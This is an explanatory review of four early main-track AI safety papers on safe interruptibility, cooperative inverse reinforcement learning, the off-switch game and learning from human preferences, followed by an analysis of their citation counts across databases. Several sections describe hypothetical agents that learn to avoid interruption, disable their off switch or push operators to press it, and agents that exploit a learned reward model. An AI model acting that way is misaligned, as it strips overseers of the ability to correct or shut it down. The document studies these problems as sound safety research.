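# How the First Main-Track AI Safety Papers Were Cited, 2016–2026

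## The four papers and what each one contributed

Research on long-term AI safety is about how people can keep control of AI systems, and get what they actually want from them, as the systems grow more capable. In the early 2010s, much of this work appeared in books, institute reports and workshop papers. In 2016 and 2017, four papers brought it into the main track of large AI conferences, the main peer-reviewed programme that runs alongside the workshops. The first was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Orseau and Armstrong (the interruptibility paper). Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, wrote the next two, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) (the CIRL paper) and *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) (the off-switch paper). The last was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues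 (the preferences paper), which has since been cited several times as often as any of the others.

### Reward, inverse reinforcement learning and corrigibility

All four papers build on reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment responds, and a reward function scores the result with a number. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Somebody has to write the reward function, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up earns the most reward by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

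Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that the main difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour equally well.

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its operators. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a corrigible system should tolerate or help with correction, not deceive its programmers, repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, and build only successors that behave the same way. This is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to resist correction or shutdown. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't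 fetch coffee while it is off.

Soares and colleagues tried the obvious fix, a reward for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is lower than what the agent expects to get by continuing to run, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is higher, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, for example by behaving alarmingly on purpose. An exact balance makes the agent indifferent to the button, but no proposal they examined met all of their requirements. They presented this work at a workshop in January 2015, so the problem had already been described, though not in a main-track paper. Later writers have often addressed only part of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), for instance, treats honesty and the repair of safety measures as further demands, beyond building agents that comply with shutdown requests and do not try to prevent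 them.

The interruptibility paper and the off-switch paper (together, the shutdown papers) are directly about corrigibility. The CIRL paper and the preferences paper are about learning what people want, and the preferences paper has no result about shutdown.

### Safely Interruptible Agents (UAI, June 2016)

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who also co-wrote *Corrigibility*, presented the interruptibility paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in Jersey City. They asked what an agent learns from people repeatedly interrupting it during training.

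The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operators shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. Trips outside therefore average a reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operators never meant to teach it. This can happen even if the robot has no concept of an off switch, as long as it treats the operators' interventions as part of its environment, like the rain.

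Orseau and Armstrong dealt with this by moving the interruption out of the environment and into the agent. When the stop signal arrives, the agent switches, with some probability, from its own policy to an "interruption policy" such as stepping back from a cliff edge. They defined an agent as safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The probability of obeying the signal has to start below 1 and rise towards 1, because an agent that always stops at the same spot never explores what lies beyond it.

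A small example shows why an agent can fail this test. Suppose each reward counts half as much as the one before. One action takes the agent to a place where it can earn 1 at every step, for a total value of 2, but where operators often force it to make a move that earns nothing. Another action keeps it where it is and earns 0.9 a step, for a total value of 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, an agent that includes them in its estimates values the first option at 1.75 or less. It therefore always chooses the second option and never returns to the place where people can interrupt it.

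Whether a learning algorithm counts interruptions in depends on a detail of its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the estimate towards the reward r that the agent has just received plus the estimated value of the next state s′, shrunk by a discount factor γ. They differ in how they value that next state:

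Q-learning: r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next

Q-learning is "off-policy" because it can learn the best policy while the agent follows a different one, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that must walk past a cliff and sometimes takes a random step. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, because it estimates the value of each step as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. Sarsa learns a path further from the edge because its estimates include the falls that random steps cause.

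Like the random steps, interruptions change which states a Q-learning agent visits but do not enter the target of its update. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, its table therefore converges to the values it would have reached without interruptions. Sarsa puts the forced action into its update, so it learns the value of acting with interruptions, as in the 1.75 example. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to draw a′ in the update from the agent's own policy and ignore the forced action.

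The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments. Its proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover only finite environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Another proof gives a weaker guarantee for an idealised agent, which no computer could run, in all deterministic computable environments. The paper also assumes that the reward function is correct to begin with. It leaves open whether the fix extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of working from a table of values. This gap matters because the preferences paper trained its agents with methods of this kind.

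### Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (NIPS, December 2016)

The CIRL paper appeared at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in giving a robot its goal by letting it watch people, infer their reward and then maximise it. The first is that a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning could end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of getting the person what the person wants. The second flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but a person who simply makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps and shows it where the spare supplies are.

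"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Because the payoffs are identical, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither is written into the rules. Later authors call games of this kind assistance games.

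Finding the best pair of policies for two cooperating players who each hold private information is, in general, so hard that standard algorithms need doubly exponential time. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ. The main theorem of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses this to reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision-maker cannot see the full state and acts on its beliefs about it. The full state here is the state of the world paired with θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's current belief about θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. The paper notes that the reduction makes the problem easier, but that POMDPs are still hard to solve.

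"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also proved that acting like an expert can be the wrong way to teach a robot. In its example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. When θ is 0.49, an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot concludes that staples matter more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is best for the human whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, but an expert who ignores the robot does this only when θ is exactly 0.5.

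The experiment tested the same point in a simulated navigation task on a grid. The human steered for the first half, then the robot inferred the reward from what it saw and steered for the second half. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, demonstrations that aimed to inform gave the robot a better estimate of the reward, and a better score, than expert demonstrations did. The human was an algorithm, so the experiment checks the theory's own predictions more than it tests how people teach.

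The CIRL paper mostly offers later authors a definition, in which getting a machine to share a person's values is a cooperative game with a hidden reward. Usable methods came more slowly. The paper conceded that nobody can program the human player to follow an agreed plan. Almost ten years later, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) still listed designing learning algorithms that provably play such games optimally as an open problem. It offered learning procedures for one subclass, communication games.

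### The Off-Switch Game (IJCAI, August 2017)

The same four authors published the off-switch paper in the main track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They applied the CIRL set-up to the shutdown problem and asked when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to produce value for the human but is unsure how much value the planned action has.

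Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which it is and decides rationally.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 (human allows it) | 0 (human presses the switch) | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

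Deferring is better because the human stops the action when it would turn out badly. The robot's incentive to keep the switch is the value of deferring minus the value of the next best option, here 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is the familiar result that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker.

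Both conditions matter. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 from acting and 10 from deferring, so it has nothing to gain from the human's judgement. If the human makes even occasional mistakes, the robot does better by disabling the switch. An uncertain robot can tolerate more mistakes. In the example, if the human makes the wrong call with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is still better than acting if e is below 0.4. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

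In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer to the human but made it less useful, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. The paper also acknowledges a weakness in its model, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the human's wishes some other way might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide.

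The sharper objection is about what the robot is uncertain about. Two years earlier, Soares and colleagues had doubted that uncertainty about goals would make a system corrigible. They imagined programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, assuming they can object if it misbehaves. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) made a version of this point within the CIRL model. When the set of rewards the robot considers is mistaken, the robot may ignore a shutdown command, and the usual fixes can violate each of the original requirements for safe shutdown.

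The objection seems right, though it narrows what the theorem proves without refuting it. The theorem assumes that the robot's starting beliefs are correct, and the off-switch paper lists mistaken models as future work. Later papers still cite it for the positive result. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sets it beside two other routes to corrigibility, making an agent indifferent to shutdown and making it act as if shutdown will never come. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown requests, cites both shutdown papers in one list of proposals for removing the incentive to avoid shutdown.

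### Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences (NIPS, December 2017)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody can write down a reward function, such as scrambling an egg. People may be unable to demonstrate these tasks but can recognise when they are done well. Having a person score everything the agent does would take far too much human time, since deep RL agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead trained a second network, a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and the agent learned from the predictions.

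Three processes run side by side. The agent acts and learns by ordinary RL, with the reward model supplying the reward. The system picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. The reward model then trains on the answers so far. To connect rewards with choices, Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards that the model predicts over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and set

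P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model gives two clips totals of 3 and 2, the predicted chance that a person picks the first clip is about 73 per cent. If the totals are equal, it is 50 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also assumes that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 73 per cent to about 71.

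On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons by a person did nearly as well as RL with the true reward function. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons. The agents learned substantially on most games, and on the driving game Enduro they beat ordinary RL, apparently because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert the agent never got past the first level. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of someone's time, without anyone writing a reward function for a backflip.

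Some of this evidence is thin. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, while the comparison curves average three or five runs. The authors, not outside contractors, gave the feedback for the backflip and two of the robotics tasks. One of their checks remains relevant, though. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent drifted into behaviour that the reward model scored highly but people would not have wanted. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

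"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" built on a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, which it cited. It described its method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. Its claimed contribution was scale. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, the paper estimated that about five hours of labelling would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage and computing would cost roughly 25 dollars, so cutting the human labour much further would have saved little.

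## How the citations grew from 2016 to 2026

In June 2026 the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site about AI risk, listed 4,803 citations for the preferences paper and 724 for the CIRL paper, or about 6.6 times as many for the preferences paper. The preferences paper is clearly far ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the database, because databases differ in which publications they cover and in how well they recognise two versions of the same paper. No reliable year-by-year counts are available for any of the four papers, so the only way to follow their growth is to compare the few totals that different sites recorded at different times.

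### How the databases count

A citation count is the number of publications in a database that cite a given paper. To calculate it, the database needs the publications' reference lists and a way to match each entry to the right record.

Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic writing, has the broadest coverage. It crawls publishers' sites, preprint servers, university repositories and researchers' own pages, and it counts citations from theses and unreviewed preprints as well as from journals and conferences. It also combines citations to different versions of a paper into one total. Its totals are therefore usually the highest. But Google doesn't publish a list of what Scholar covers or offer bulk downloads, so outsiders can't check a total or look up what it was in 2019.

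Semantic Scholar is a free search engine from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It collects papers from more than 50 sources, including preprint servers, publishers and its own web crawler, and extracts references from the text. This suits machine learning, where most papers appear as preprints. Semantic Scholar also labels some citations "influential" to separate them from passing mentions.

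Crossref, a non-profit where publishers register DOIs (permanent identifiers for academic papers), counts many fewer citations. It counts a citation only if the citing paper's publisher has supplied the reference list and the cited paper has a DOI registered with Crossref. Many machine learning citations don't meet these conditions. NIPS did not register DOIs for its 2016 and 2017 papers, and preprints on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, get their DOIs from a different agency, DataCite.

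OpenAlex is a free catalogue that the non-profit OurResearch launched in 2022 to replace a database Microsoft had closed. It combines Crossref's data with records from repositories, preprint servers and subject indexes, so it can include papers without a DOI. For example, one researcher's most cited article, from a dental journal, has no DOI but has 155 citations in OpenAlex, which took the record from PubMed, an index of medical papers (discussion started by Dumlao, 2025, *Total works and cites don't match sums in counts by year*).

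Duplicate records can raise or lower a paper's citation count. If a database has two records for a cited paper, each record gets only part of the citations. If it has two records for a citing paper, such as a preprint and the later conference version, the same citation can count twice. Double counting probably adds more citations to the preferences paper than to the others because more papers cite it, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

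### Which versions of the four papers exist

The four papers left quite different trails for the databases to follow.

| Paper | Preprint on arXiv | DOI for the main-track version | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | none | none | copies on Oxford websites |
| CIRL | yes | none | – |
| Off-switch | November 2016 | yes | AAAI workshop paper, February 2017 |
| Preferences | June 2017 | none | – |

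The interruptibility paper has the weakest bibliographic record. dblp, a computer science bibliography, has only a conference entry for it, but has both conference and preprint entries for another paper Orseau co-wrote for the same 2016 conference, on a decision method called Thompson sampling. A publication list titled *Stuart Armstrong* includes ten of Armstrong's 23 works as preprints, and the interruptibility paper isn't one of them. Oxford's repository record for Orseau and Armstrong has page numbers and an ISBN for the proceedings volume, but no DOI.

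This keeps the paper out of Crossref's counts. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex can count its citations only if they get a record from somewhere else and match references to it by title. Google Scholar should miss the fewest citations, because the Oxford repository has held a copy since 26 May 2016, a month before the conference, and the Future of Humanity Institute's website also hosted the full text. The paper's count is probably too low in most databases. Fewer papers may also have cited it because it had no arXiv preprint, since many machine learning researchers find new work by watching arXiv.

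"The Off-Switch Game" has the opposite problem of too many versions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) posted the preprint on 24 November 2016 and revised it twice the following spring. A second version appeared on 4 February 2017 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI conference in San Francisco. The main-track version followed at IJCAI in August, with a DOI. All three have the same title and the same four authors, and dblp keeps separate records for the workshop and IJCAI versions.

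For example, if 100 papers cited the off-switch paper, 60 through the preprint, 30 through the IJCAI version and 10 through the workshop version, a database that joined the three records would show 100 citations. If the database kept the records separate, the largest would show 60, and a reader who looked only at that one would underestimate the count by 40 per cent.

The off-switch paper was cited as a preprint before its IJCAI version appeared. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reworked the model so that the human is a full player with their own strategy. It is dated 12 June 2017, two months before IJCAI, and cites the off-switch paper as a 2016 work. Any yearly series for the off-switch paper should therefore start with the preprint to include the earliest responses.

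Citation data for the two NIPS papers has to come mostly from their preprint records. A bibliography entry generated from OpenAlex lists the paper by Christiano and colleagues under arXiv, with the preprint's DOI and no mention of NIPS. Rankless' profile *Anca D. Dragan*, which is built on OpenAlex data, lists the CIRL paper she co-wrote under arXiv but gives the volume and page numbers of the NIPS proceedings, so OpenAlex seems to have merged the two versions.

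Crossref can't be used to compare the four papers because only the off-switch paper, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has a DOI registered there, for its IJCAI version. Crossref would therefore show citations for that paper alone.

### The totals

The available totals come from three websites, none of which is itself one of the big databases.

| Site | Date of the copy | Preferences | CIRL | Off-switch | Interruptibility |
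|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longterm Wiki | June 2026 | 4,803 | 724 | – | – |
| Longterm Wiki | April 2026 | – | – | 183 | – |
| Emergent Mind | unknown | 2,617 | 615 | 124 | – |
| Rankless (OpenAlex data) | June 2026 | – | 56 | – | – |

A dash means that no count is available.

The Longterm Wiki's numbers almost certainly come from Semantic Scholar, because the wiki's page on the off-switch paper splits them the way Semantic Scholar does, into 183 citations of which 4 are "influential". The page wrongly lists Smitha Milli as an author and describes an uncertain robot as indifferent to shutdown, when the paper proves that such a robot has a positive reason to leave the switch working. The count looks like an automatic import, so these mistakes needn't affect it, but a number taken directly from Semantic Scholar would be better.

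The wiki's figures for the preferences and CIRL papers are the best ones to compare because they come from the same site and date. The preferences paper has 6.6 times as many citations, but that ratio slightly understates the gap because the preferences paper came out a year later. Since their respective NIPS conferences, the preferences paper has averaged about 565 citations a year and the CIRL paper about 76, a ratio of 7.4. The off-switch paper's figure is two months older, too old for a precise ratio with the other two, but two months can't account for the gap of more than 500 citations between it and the CIRL paper.

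The citation counts on Emergent Mind, a site that summarises research papers, put the three papers in the same order. On that site, the preferences paper has 4.3 times as many citations as the CIRL paper and 21 times as many as the off-switch paper. These ratios are weaker evidence, since the dates of the counts are unknown and the site may not have updated all three pages at the same time.

Rankless lists only 56 citations for the CIRL paper, a thirteenth of the wiki's 724 for the same month. Part of the gap arises because Rankless leaves out citations from papers that nobody has cited yet. This rule cuts the count for Dragan's whole body of work from about 8,200 to about 4,000. If it had the same effect on the CIRL paper, the unfiltered count would be roughly 115, still less than a sixth of the wiki's. The rest of the gap must come from citing papers that OpenAlex lacks or has failed to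 match. Dividing the wiki's 4,803 citations for the preferences paper by Rankless's 56 for the CIRL paper would give a ratio of 86, compared with 6.6 when both counts come from the wiki, and nearly all of that difference would come from switching databases.

The interruptibility paper's citations can be given only a loose upper limit. Rankless' *Laurent Orseau* showed 276 citations in 2025 for all 17 of the Orseau papers in its data, counted by the same rule. Even that limit is doubtful, because dblp lists 15 conference papers by Orseau through 2017. A total of only 17 papers in 2025, journal articles included, suggests that OpenAlex has missed some, possibly including the interruptibility paper. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether the interruptibility paper has more or fewer citations than the CIRL paper, let alone the off-switch paper.

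Rankings within one conference avoid some of these problems, because the papers are about the same age and have the same kind of record. Paper Digest, a service that ranks conference papers by influence, placed the paper by Christiano and colleagues 15th among the papers of NeurIPS 2017 in its March 2026 edition. The conference accepted 679 papers that year, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. The papers it was ranked against included "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models.

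### Counts from before 2022

The most useful early record of citations to AI safety papers is Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released in December 2020. It lists research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of the roughly 360 papers, reports and books that safety organisations had produced since 2016, and added about 570 other items, such as older work and blog posts. Their list of organisations includes DeepMind, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so the four papers fall within the part of the literature they tried hardest to cover.

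Riedel and Deibel took the citation counts from Google Scholar with a plug-in for Zotero, a reference manager. Google Scholar blocks users who send too many requests, so the plug-in sometimes returned nothing, and they filled in those counts by hand. They also corrected a couple of counts where they noticed that the plug-in had confused one paper with another. Anyone can download the resulting spreadsheet. It is a good source for the size of the gap before language-model developers adopted the preferences paper's method in 2022, because it uses a single database and the counts date from roughly the same time.

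Riedel and Deibel called the drawbacks of measuring research by counting papers or citations "massive". At best, they wrote, citations are "a measure of the amount of discussion about a paper", which is a poor guide to importance for much the same reason that the most discussed topics on Twitter are not the most important ones. They also warned that the top of any ranking depends heavily on which papers count as safety papers, because borderline papers have wider audiences and can dominate the counts. This warning applies well to the preferences paper, since people can use its method to train agents without any interest in long-term safety.

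The size of the database also suggests that most of the citations came from outside the safety literature. The two groups total about 930 items. Even if all of them had cited the preferences paper, which is impossible because many are older than it is, they would account for less than a fifth of its 4,803 citations. This isn't proof, because the safety literature has grown a lot since 2020, but it would have had to grow enormously to supply most of those citations.

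How they dated papers also matters for drawing a growth curve. They dated preprints by first appearance and published papers by publication date, and they noted that a long wait between the two makes a published paper look well cited for its age. Their example is "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that was available from at least 2017 but not formally published until 2020. The off-switch paper was available nine months before publication, and the preferences paper six months before.

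Their data also showed 73 technical safety papers from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, and they suspected that part of the drop came from papers they had not yet found. Citation counts lag in the same way, so in any yearly series downloaded in 2026, the last year or so will look lower than its eventual total.

### What can be said about the growth

OpenAlex supplies citation counts by year for free, but some of its yearly figures have been badly wrong. Dumlao, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, collected data on thousands of researchers in January 2025 and found that for many of them the yearly counts added up to far more than the stated total. Jack Young, a librarian at McMaster University, had found the same problem and gave the example of a researcher whose yearly counts added up to 1,467 while the website showed a total of 958. Another user, Gabor Schubert,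 then rebuilt that researcher's yearly counts from the citing papers.

| Year | Rebuilt from the citing papers | Yearly count from OpenAlex | Excess in OpenAlex's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 36 | 37 | 3% |
| 2019 | 38 | 48 | 26% |
| 2020 | 73 | 118 | 62% |
| 2021 | 115 | 186 | 62% |
| 2022 | 139 | 234 | 68% |
| 2023 | 174 | 304 | 75% |
| 2024 | 177 | 328 | 85% |

The rebuilt counts for all years add up to 956, almost exactly the total on the website, so they are probably correct. They agree with OpenAlex's yearly counts until 2018 and then diverge. Citations to this researcher rose about fivefold between 2018 and 2024, but OpenAlex's counts showed a rise of almost ninefold. This error matters here because it exaggerates growth in the same years when the preferences paper would be expected to take off.

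The faulty counts were for authors, and nobody in the discussion showed that the yearly counts for single papers had the same fault. Still, Schubert's method is safer. It searches OpenAlex for every paper that cites a given work and sorts the results by year of publication. It has small errors, and Schubert found a paper dated 2001 that supposedly cited an article from 2012. The method also avoids a documented OpenAlex limit, which excludes anything more than ten years old from the yearly counts for authors. If a similar limit applied to single papers, the earliest citations to the interruptibility and CIRL papers would now be dropping out, but in March 2025 the yearly counts still went back to 2012.

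Schubert also suggested that OpenAlex may sometimes count citations and sometimes count citing papers. An article that cites three works by one author makes three citations but is only one citing paper. Similarly, *ShutdownMod* cites both shutdown papers and adds one to each paper's count, so the sum of the two counts would overstate how many papers cite work on shutdown.

The Longterm Wiki's citation counts are higher than Emergent Mind's by 84 per cent for the preferences paper, 48 per cent for the off-switch paper and 18 per cent for the CIRL paper. It is likely that Emergent Mind's counts are older and that the preferences paper grew much faster in between, since a difference in database size alone should produce more similar gaps. If both sites draw on the same database, the preferences paper gained 2,186 citations between the two counts and the CIRL paper gained 109, or about 20 to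 1. That is three times the ratio of their overall totals, so the preferences paper's lead would have been widening quickly.

This reading depends on guesses about where Emergent Mind gets its numbers and when it collected them. The totals also don't show when the rise happened, since a jump in 2023 and steady growth since 2019 could both produce them. The off-switch paper's 48 per cent rise may not all reflect new interest in shutdown. If a database merged two of the paper's three records between the two snapshots, the count would have gone up without any new citations.

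## Which research communities cite each paper

Most citations of the preferences paper seem to come from people who train AI systems, first in simulation and robotics and later with language models. The known citers of the shutdown papers are mainly theorists and philosophers who study the shutdown problem. Some of those theorists also cite the CIRL paper, as do some roboticists. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the citing papers by field, so this account relies on examples, which can show that a field cites a paper but not what share of the citations it supplies.

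### How to measure each field's share

Each research community's share of a paper's citations wouldn't be hard to measure. It would mean drawing a random sample of the citing papers from each year, sorting them by venue and subject, and reporting each share with the sample size. The sample has to be random because search engines tend to list much-cited papers first, and for "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" those are probably about language models.

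OpenAlex's software assigns topics to papers and could do a first sort, but someone should check the results by hand. Venue alone can mislead, since two of the papers below analyse the same off-switch model, but one appeared at a computer science conference and the other in a philosophy journal. Broad subject labels can also mislead, because a paper on training robots and a paper on training chatbots could both be labelled "artificial intelligence".

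If 20 papers in a random sample of 100 are about robotics, the true share is probably between 12 and 28 per cent. A sample of this size can show which field is larger when the gap is wide, but it can't detect a shift of a few points from one year to the next. The off-switch paper had only 183 citations in April 2026, so one person could read the whole list.

Equal samples from each year also need weighting by that year's citation count. Suppose robotics makes up 40 per cent of the sample for a year with 100 citations and 5 per cent for a year with 1,000. The unweighted average is 22.5 per cent, but only 40 + 50 = 90 of the 1,100 citations came from robotics, or about 8 per cent.

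### The interruptibility paper: multi-agent learning, test environments and philosophy

Four researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote an early follow-up, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017). They studied what happens when several agents learn side by side and people can interrupt any of them. They presented it at NIPS 2017, the same conference as the preferences paper.

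"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" gives an example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is so close behind that braking could cause a crash. Braking slows both cars and costs them reward, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because Adam then never brakes. Adam's controls still work, but he is now afraid to use them. Making each car safely interruptible on its own wouldn't prevent this.

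Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires an agent to approach the best possible policy, but when several agents learn at once, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore required instead that agents keep trying every action and that interruptions not change what an agent learns from a given step. Q-learning agents meet these conditions if they can see everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own.

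The proof uses a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 and score a point if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but picks at random a fifth of the time. It then picks 0 in 10 per cent of rounds, so the first agent scores 10 per cent of the time when it picks 0. If operators force the second agent to pick 1 in half of all rounds, that rate falls to 5 per cent. The first agent can't see the interruptions, but they change what it learns about its own action. To fix this, every agent gets a signal whenever an operator interrupts any of them, and they all discard that step. Like the original paper, this one contains proofs and leaves neural networks for later work.

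*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned interruptibility into a test for learning algorithms. Its eight authors, all at DeepMind, included Orseau and three authors of the preferences paper, so part of this early interest came from the same few people. In the off-switch environment, an agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must cross a cell that has a 50% chance of holding it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables this mechanism.

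An agent earns more points by pressing the button. If the direct route takes 10 steps, an agent that ignores the button averages 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 100 = −30 points. If the detour to the button adds 5 steps, an agent that presses it gets 35 points. Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only the episodes without an interruption. The detour lowers that score because it adds steps.

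"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on safe interruptibility and seven other safety problems. Both learned to collect the visible reward, and both did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from that reward. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm has a mechanism for pursuing a goal it can't observe. The interruptibility environment is also harsher than the setting of Orseau and Armstrong's original result for Q-learning, which covers interruptions that override the agent's action. In the gridworld, an interruption traps the agent in a cell.

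Philosophers have mostly cited the interruptibility paper as part of a group. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, lists 12 papers as the "nascent literature" on the problem, including the interruptibility, CIRL and off-switch papers and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, but not the preferences paper. Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents. They show that, under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so.

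In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad groups the three papers as formal work used to argue that it is not so hard to build agents that accept shutdown. He contrasts them with later theorems that support the opposite conclusion. Neither philosopher builds on Orseau and Armstrong's method, so these citations are evidence that the paper is a landmark in the debate, but they don't show that anyone uses its algorithm.

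### The "big red button" in the press

The general press also covered the interruptibility paper. In June 2016, Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* presented it as a way to stop AI from causing harm. Newsweek wrote that the paper's methods "could one day save the world". ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* described an attempt to stop robots from ruling humanity, and a World Economic Forum (2016) article covered the research alongside a robot that decides whether to prick people's fingers.

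The phrase "the big red button" came from the paper, in which a human operator may need to press the button to stop a harmful sequence of actions. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) was much drier, and described a method for repeatedly interrupting learning agents without their learning about the interruptions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues called the newspapers' description misleading, since installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch. They cited articles from Business Insider, Newsweek and Wired, but a magazine article that names a paper normally adds nothing to the paper's citation count.

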